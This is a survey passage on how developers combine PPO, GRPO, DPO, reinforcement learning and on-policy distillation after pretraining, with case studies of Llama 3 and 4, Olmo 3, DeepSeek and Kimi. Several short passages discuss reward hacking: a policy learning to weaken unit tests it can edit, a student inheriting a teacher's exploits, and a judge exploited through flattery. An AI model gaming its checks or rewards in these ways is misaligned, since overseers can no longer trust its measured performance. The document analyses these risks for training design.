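PPO makes more sense when a team has many relevant unlabeled prompts and a reward model it can use for several runs. The team also needs enough memory for the critic or a critic much smaller than the policy. The case for PPO is weaker when responses are very long, since generation then takes up most of the budget.

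GRPO removes the critic but requires generating several responses to each prompt, so it is most attractive when memory is limited, generation is fast and a program can check the answers. If the policy succeeds on almost none of the prompts, most groups provide no training signal but still take compute to generate.

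## What developers of large models report using

Developers' reports mostly describe pipelines, in which one model goes through several kinds of training in turn. Some pipelines include both DPO and reinforcement learning, some include only one of them, and several of the newest have no KL penalty. Lambert and Timbers (2026) compare many of them in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. The table follows their survey, except for the Llama 4 row, which comes from Meta's own announcement:

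| Model | Date | Order of training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more of each |
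| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Light supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning on text, reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic and general tasks |
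| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, then distillation into one |

Developers' reports show which methods they chose, but the developers have seldom tested the alternatives as carefully. The reasons they give are therefore weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, although they come from work on much larger models.

### Llama 3: six rounds of DPO

Meta had used PPO for Llama 2 and tried it again for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less compute at that scale and performed better, especially on tests of how well a model follows precise instructions. Meta gives no scores and does not describe how it tuned PPO. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, small changes to PPO's settings changed whether PPO or DPO did better, so Meta's finding is hard to generalise.

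Meta's use of DPO was also far from purely offline, since each of its six rounds began with new comparisons. Annotators held conversations with recent models, compared responses from two different models at each turn, and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. They could also edit the better response to improve it. Meta kept only the pairs in the top two levels and discarded those where the responses were too similar.

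Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, because those came from models closer to the current policy. This fits the evidence that old comparisons become less useful for DPO sooner than for a reward model.

Meta used Llama 3's reward model to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, not to supply a reward for reinforcement learning. The latest model typically wrote between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, this selection has a KL divergence of between 1.4 and 2.4, so a single round exploits the reward model's errors only modestly. The effect can build up over six rounds, but the new human comparisons in each round give Meta a chance to correct the reward model.

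Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and made two changes to the DPO loss. One was to leave out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response. These tokens occur in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other. When Meta included them, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspects the conflicting updates caused this.

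The other change was a supervised term, with a coefficient of 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Meta added it partly to prevent that probability from falling, an effect Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The term's influence relative to DPO grows during training, because its weight stays constant while DPO's shrinks as the policy learns a pair. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05. If the supervised term averages over the tokens, its weight for a response of 284 tokens (the average in Meta's comparisons) is only 0.0007. DPO's weight falls to about the same value when the gap in implicit reward reaches 5.

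Llama 3's training used automatic checks, though not as rewards. Meta found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to programming problems did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran each solution through a parser, a code-style checker and unit tests, and asked the model to revise those that failed. It built about a million training dialogues this way, keeping only those that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

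The model also wrote the unit tests, and when a solution failed, it could change either the code or the test. In a supervised pipeline, a weakened test lets some bad examples into the training data. If the same tests supplied a reward, a policy could learn to weaken them, so developers who use such tests as rewards need ones that the policy can't edit.

### Llama 4: DPO after reinforcement learning

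A year later, Meta had made reinforcement learning the main stage, with a small role for DPO at the end. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can "over-constrain the model". A policy that has learned to answer in one way explores less during reinforcement learning, and Meta found that this lowered accuracy on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

Meta therefore made the supervised stage much lighter. It used earlier Llama models to judge which examples were easy, removed more than half of the data, and trained on the harder examples that remained. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training at the time, it removed 95% of the data.

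During reinforcement learning, Meta alternated between training the policy and using it to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with zero advantage, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Meta reports that filtering prompts during training improved the trade-off between compute and accuracy.

Meta used the final, light round of DPO to address what it calls corner cases in response quality. At that point the policy no longer needs to explore, so it matters less if DPO narrows its behaviour. Meta attributes a "step change in performance" during reinforcement learning to its choice of harder prompts. Its announcement doesn't measure the effect of the new order separately or specify the reinforcement learning algorithm, the source of the reward or the value of $\beta$.

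### DPO before verifiable rewards

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, use DPO before reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the last of its three training stages. Olmo 3 uses the same order to train a model that writes out its reasoning, and its DPO pairs include whole reasoning traces.

Lambert, who helped develop both models, says Olmo 3's developers built those pairs by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, such as the versions of Qwen3 with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a clear gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. This also avoids the cost of human comparisons, because the developers know in advance which response is likely to be better.

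Delta learning seems to conflict with the evidence that DPO works best on responses like the policy's own. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 benefited from including some responses from the model being trained. One possible explanation is that Olmo 3's supervised stage had already taught it to imitate text from many other models, so Qwen3's responses were not very different from its own. Lambert hypothesizes that DPO works particularly well in recipes that rely heavily on other models' text.

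Developers use DPO in similar ways for smaller models. SmolLM 3 (July 2025) was trained with DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. For LFM2 (November 2025), Liquid AI used a length-normalised version on semi-online data, followed by a final stage with verifiable rewards. For Nemotron 3 (December 2025), NVIDIA combined DPO with a related loss for classifying single responses as good or bad, using data scored by a generative reward model.

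Researchers outside these companies have also adopted the order. For *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) wanted a realistic test of whether someone can detect which texts a model was trained on, so they trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model in three stages. They used supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, then DPO on 260,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts, all on 32 GPUs. They describe these stages as typical of current practice.

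Meta's warning about DPO conflicts with the Olmo 3 recipe, but both could be right for their own models. DPO on a stronger model's responses can teach a policy that rarely solves a problem enough to start earning rewards, but it may remove useful variety from a policy that already solves many problems in different ways. None of these reports compares the two orders on the same model and data.

### DeepSeek: from one long run to specialist teachers

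DeepSeek's recipes have relied on GRPO and, according to Lambert and Timbers, have no DPO stage. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, DeepSeek applied GRPO to the pretrained model with no supervised stage. Training for DeepSeek-R1 began with a small amount of supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek then selected good responses from the resulting model for another supervised stage and finished with more reinforcement learning.

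By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had started to divide this work among several models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it used reinforcement learning to train six specialist models, fine-tuned one model on their responses, and then ran GRPO on a mixture of tasks. For DeepSeek-V4, it used more than ten specialists and replaced the mixed GRPO run with distillation.

The method is *on-policy distillation*. The student model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a specialist teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as

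$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$th teacher and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. This is the same reverse KL divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty, but here it measures the distance to a better model instead of to the starting point.

Distillation is closely related to the RLHF objective. For a single teacher $\pi_E$, inserting the reference model's probability into the logarithm gives

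$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, with $\beta = 1$ and the teacher's log-ratio as the reward. That log-ratio is also the implicit reward that DPO would assign to the teacher. The best policy under this objective is the teacher itself, so further training can't lead the student to new exploits, as it can with a learned reward. But the student will learn any exploit the teacher has already learned.

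When a student model learns from several teachers, the choice of teacher for each prompt affects what it learns. Suppose a mathematics specialist gives the right answer 99% of the time and a writing specialist 50% of the time, with only one wrong answer possible. If both count equally, the loss is lowest when the student gives the right answer about 91% of the time, compared with 99% if it learns from the mathematics specialist alone. DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the specialist relevant to each task, and Lambert and Timbers describe the general method as using the relevant teacher for each response.

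Many earlier systems estimated the divergence from the sampled token alone and treated the log-ratio as an advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning code. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing a teacher's scores for a million-token response would take about 200 GB at 2 bytes each. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last hidden layer, which is much smaller, and recomputes the scores during training.

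The same report describes a source of bias unrelated to the reward. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt a job at any time to make room for another. If the software restarted interrupted responses from the beginning, short responses would be more likely to finish, and the policy would learn to write shorter ones. If the chance of interruption were 2% per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response would finish without interruption 98% of the time, and a 16,000-token response only 72%. DeepSeek therefore records every token as the model generates it and resumes interrupted responses where they stopped.

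Lambert and Timbers trace this use of several teachers to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, from January 2026, which had about six. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June, has more than ten and goes through the process twice. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the change. First, reinforcement learning had become expensive, and when one run covers mathematics, programming and agentic tasks, gains in one area eventually reduce performance in another. Second, specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can work on them at the same time. Third, researchers had learned more about making on-policy distillation work. DeepSeek likewise reports that distillation avoids the performance losses that often come from mixing tasks in reinforcement learning or from averaging the specialists' weights.

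Other developers still use reinforcement learning in stages. For MAI-Thinking-1, also from June 2026, Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them by supervised fine-tuning on their responses, and then ran reinforcement learning again. GLM-5 was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agentic tasks, then general ones, with distillation between stages.

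### Who has dropped the KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the recent models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 left out the KL penalty when training with rule-based rewards. They warn that leaving it out is riskier when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, don't use a reference model at all.

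The usual argument for dropping the KL penalty, which Lambert makes, is that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. This is consistent with the experiments in which the penalty lowered accuracy when a program checked the answers. But Deng and colleagues' experiments showed that such checks can have loopholes too.

The argument also doesn't cover *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in real and synthetic environments. Only some of the rewards in this stage come from programs. For general prompts, a version of the model acts as a critic (a judge, unlike the critic in PPO) and ranks responses by comparing pairs against criteria, some of them written by people. By Lambert's account, Kimi K2 was still trained without a KL penalty.

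While training *Kimi K2*, Moonshot continually updates the critic that judges the policy's responses, using responses to prompts with verifiable answers. This could stop the policy from exploiting a fixed set of errors in the critic, much as new human comparisons can. The critic is probably weakest on matters such as tone and flattery, because prompts with checkable answers provide little information about them.

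The approach has not prevented strong results at a very large scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports benchmark scores close to those of leading Western models. However, benchmarks might not reveal flattery or similar exploits, and these results don't show whether a penalty would have helped or hurt K3.

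TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, provides a more direct test of the KL penalty. Lambert, one of its developers, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it ($\beta = 0$). Instability increased when the agent took more than 10 turns and did not occur when it took fewer than 5.

Developers sometimes omit the KL penalty to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics trained on only two H100 GPUs. These could not hold both the policy and a reference model, so the developers ran GRPO without a KL penalty. Their reward multiplies an accuracy score by a format score, so a wrong answer receives no reward even if it is well formatted.

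Developers can still measure the KL divergence when they don't penalise it. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo 2 7B with $\beta = 0$ and about a million sampled responses. The verifiable reward rose steadily, while the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. He considers this pattern healthy, and considers a very large KL divergence a likely sign of a bug or a broken model.

Some developers still use the KL penalty. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek kept the KL term and corrected its gradient. Open Instruct, the Allen Institute's training library, uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 by default, although the OLMo 2 run set it to zero.

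### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

A policy trained without the KL penalty can still be limited in other ways. Lambert argues that in long agentic tasks, the more urgent problem is drift from the policy that generated the responses. A task of more than 20 turns takes so long that the policy may change several times before the task ends. Small differences between the generation and training software add to the mismatch.

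PPO's clipping is meant to handle this kind of drift, but it relies on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which can be misleading for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, far above the usual limit of 1.2, although the policy has hardly changed. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 is 100 times larger, but its ratio is only 1.18.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), a 2026 method that Lambert describes, uses the difference in probability instead of the ratio and leaves a token out of the update when the difference is too large. GLM-5 and the Kimi models are trained with their own rules for leaving out tokens whose probabilities have moved too far. These rules limit how stale the training data can be, but they don't stop a policy from moving steadily towards an exploit over many updates. With a learned reward, they can't replace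 the protection that a fixed reference model is meant to give.

### Alternatives or successive stages

Llama 3 is the clearest case of a developer treating PPO and DPO as alternatives, because Meta tried both and kept DPO. Tülu 3, Olmo 3, LFM2 and Llama 4 use DPO and reinforcement learning for different purposes in the same pipeline. DPO adjusts qualities that a person or another model can judge by comparing responses, and reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks where the policy can make many attempts and receive a score. According to Lambert and Timbers' survey, the large DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models go from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning without DPO.

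The methods used to train closed models are harder to determine. Lambert and Timbers describe closed recipes in 2024 as having many stages of RLHF. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022 but gave no KL coefficient in its 2025 accounts of the GPT-4o rollback.

Lambert says many of the largest models are trained without DPO because it leads to a good model but not the best one. He thinks most large laboratories have enough engineers to use more difficult methods that can produce better models. The reports don't contain enough evidence to confirm his judgement, because developers who skip DPO seldom publish what it would have added. His judgement is consistent with the experiments in which training on fresh responses did better, and with the lower cost that makes DPO attractive to smaller teams.
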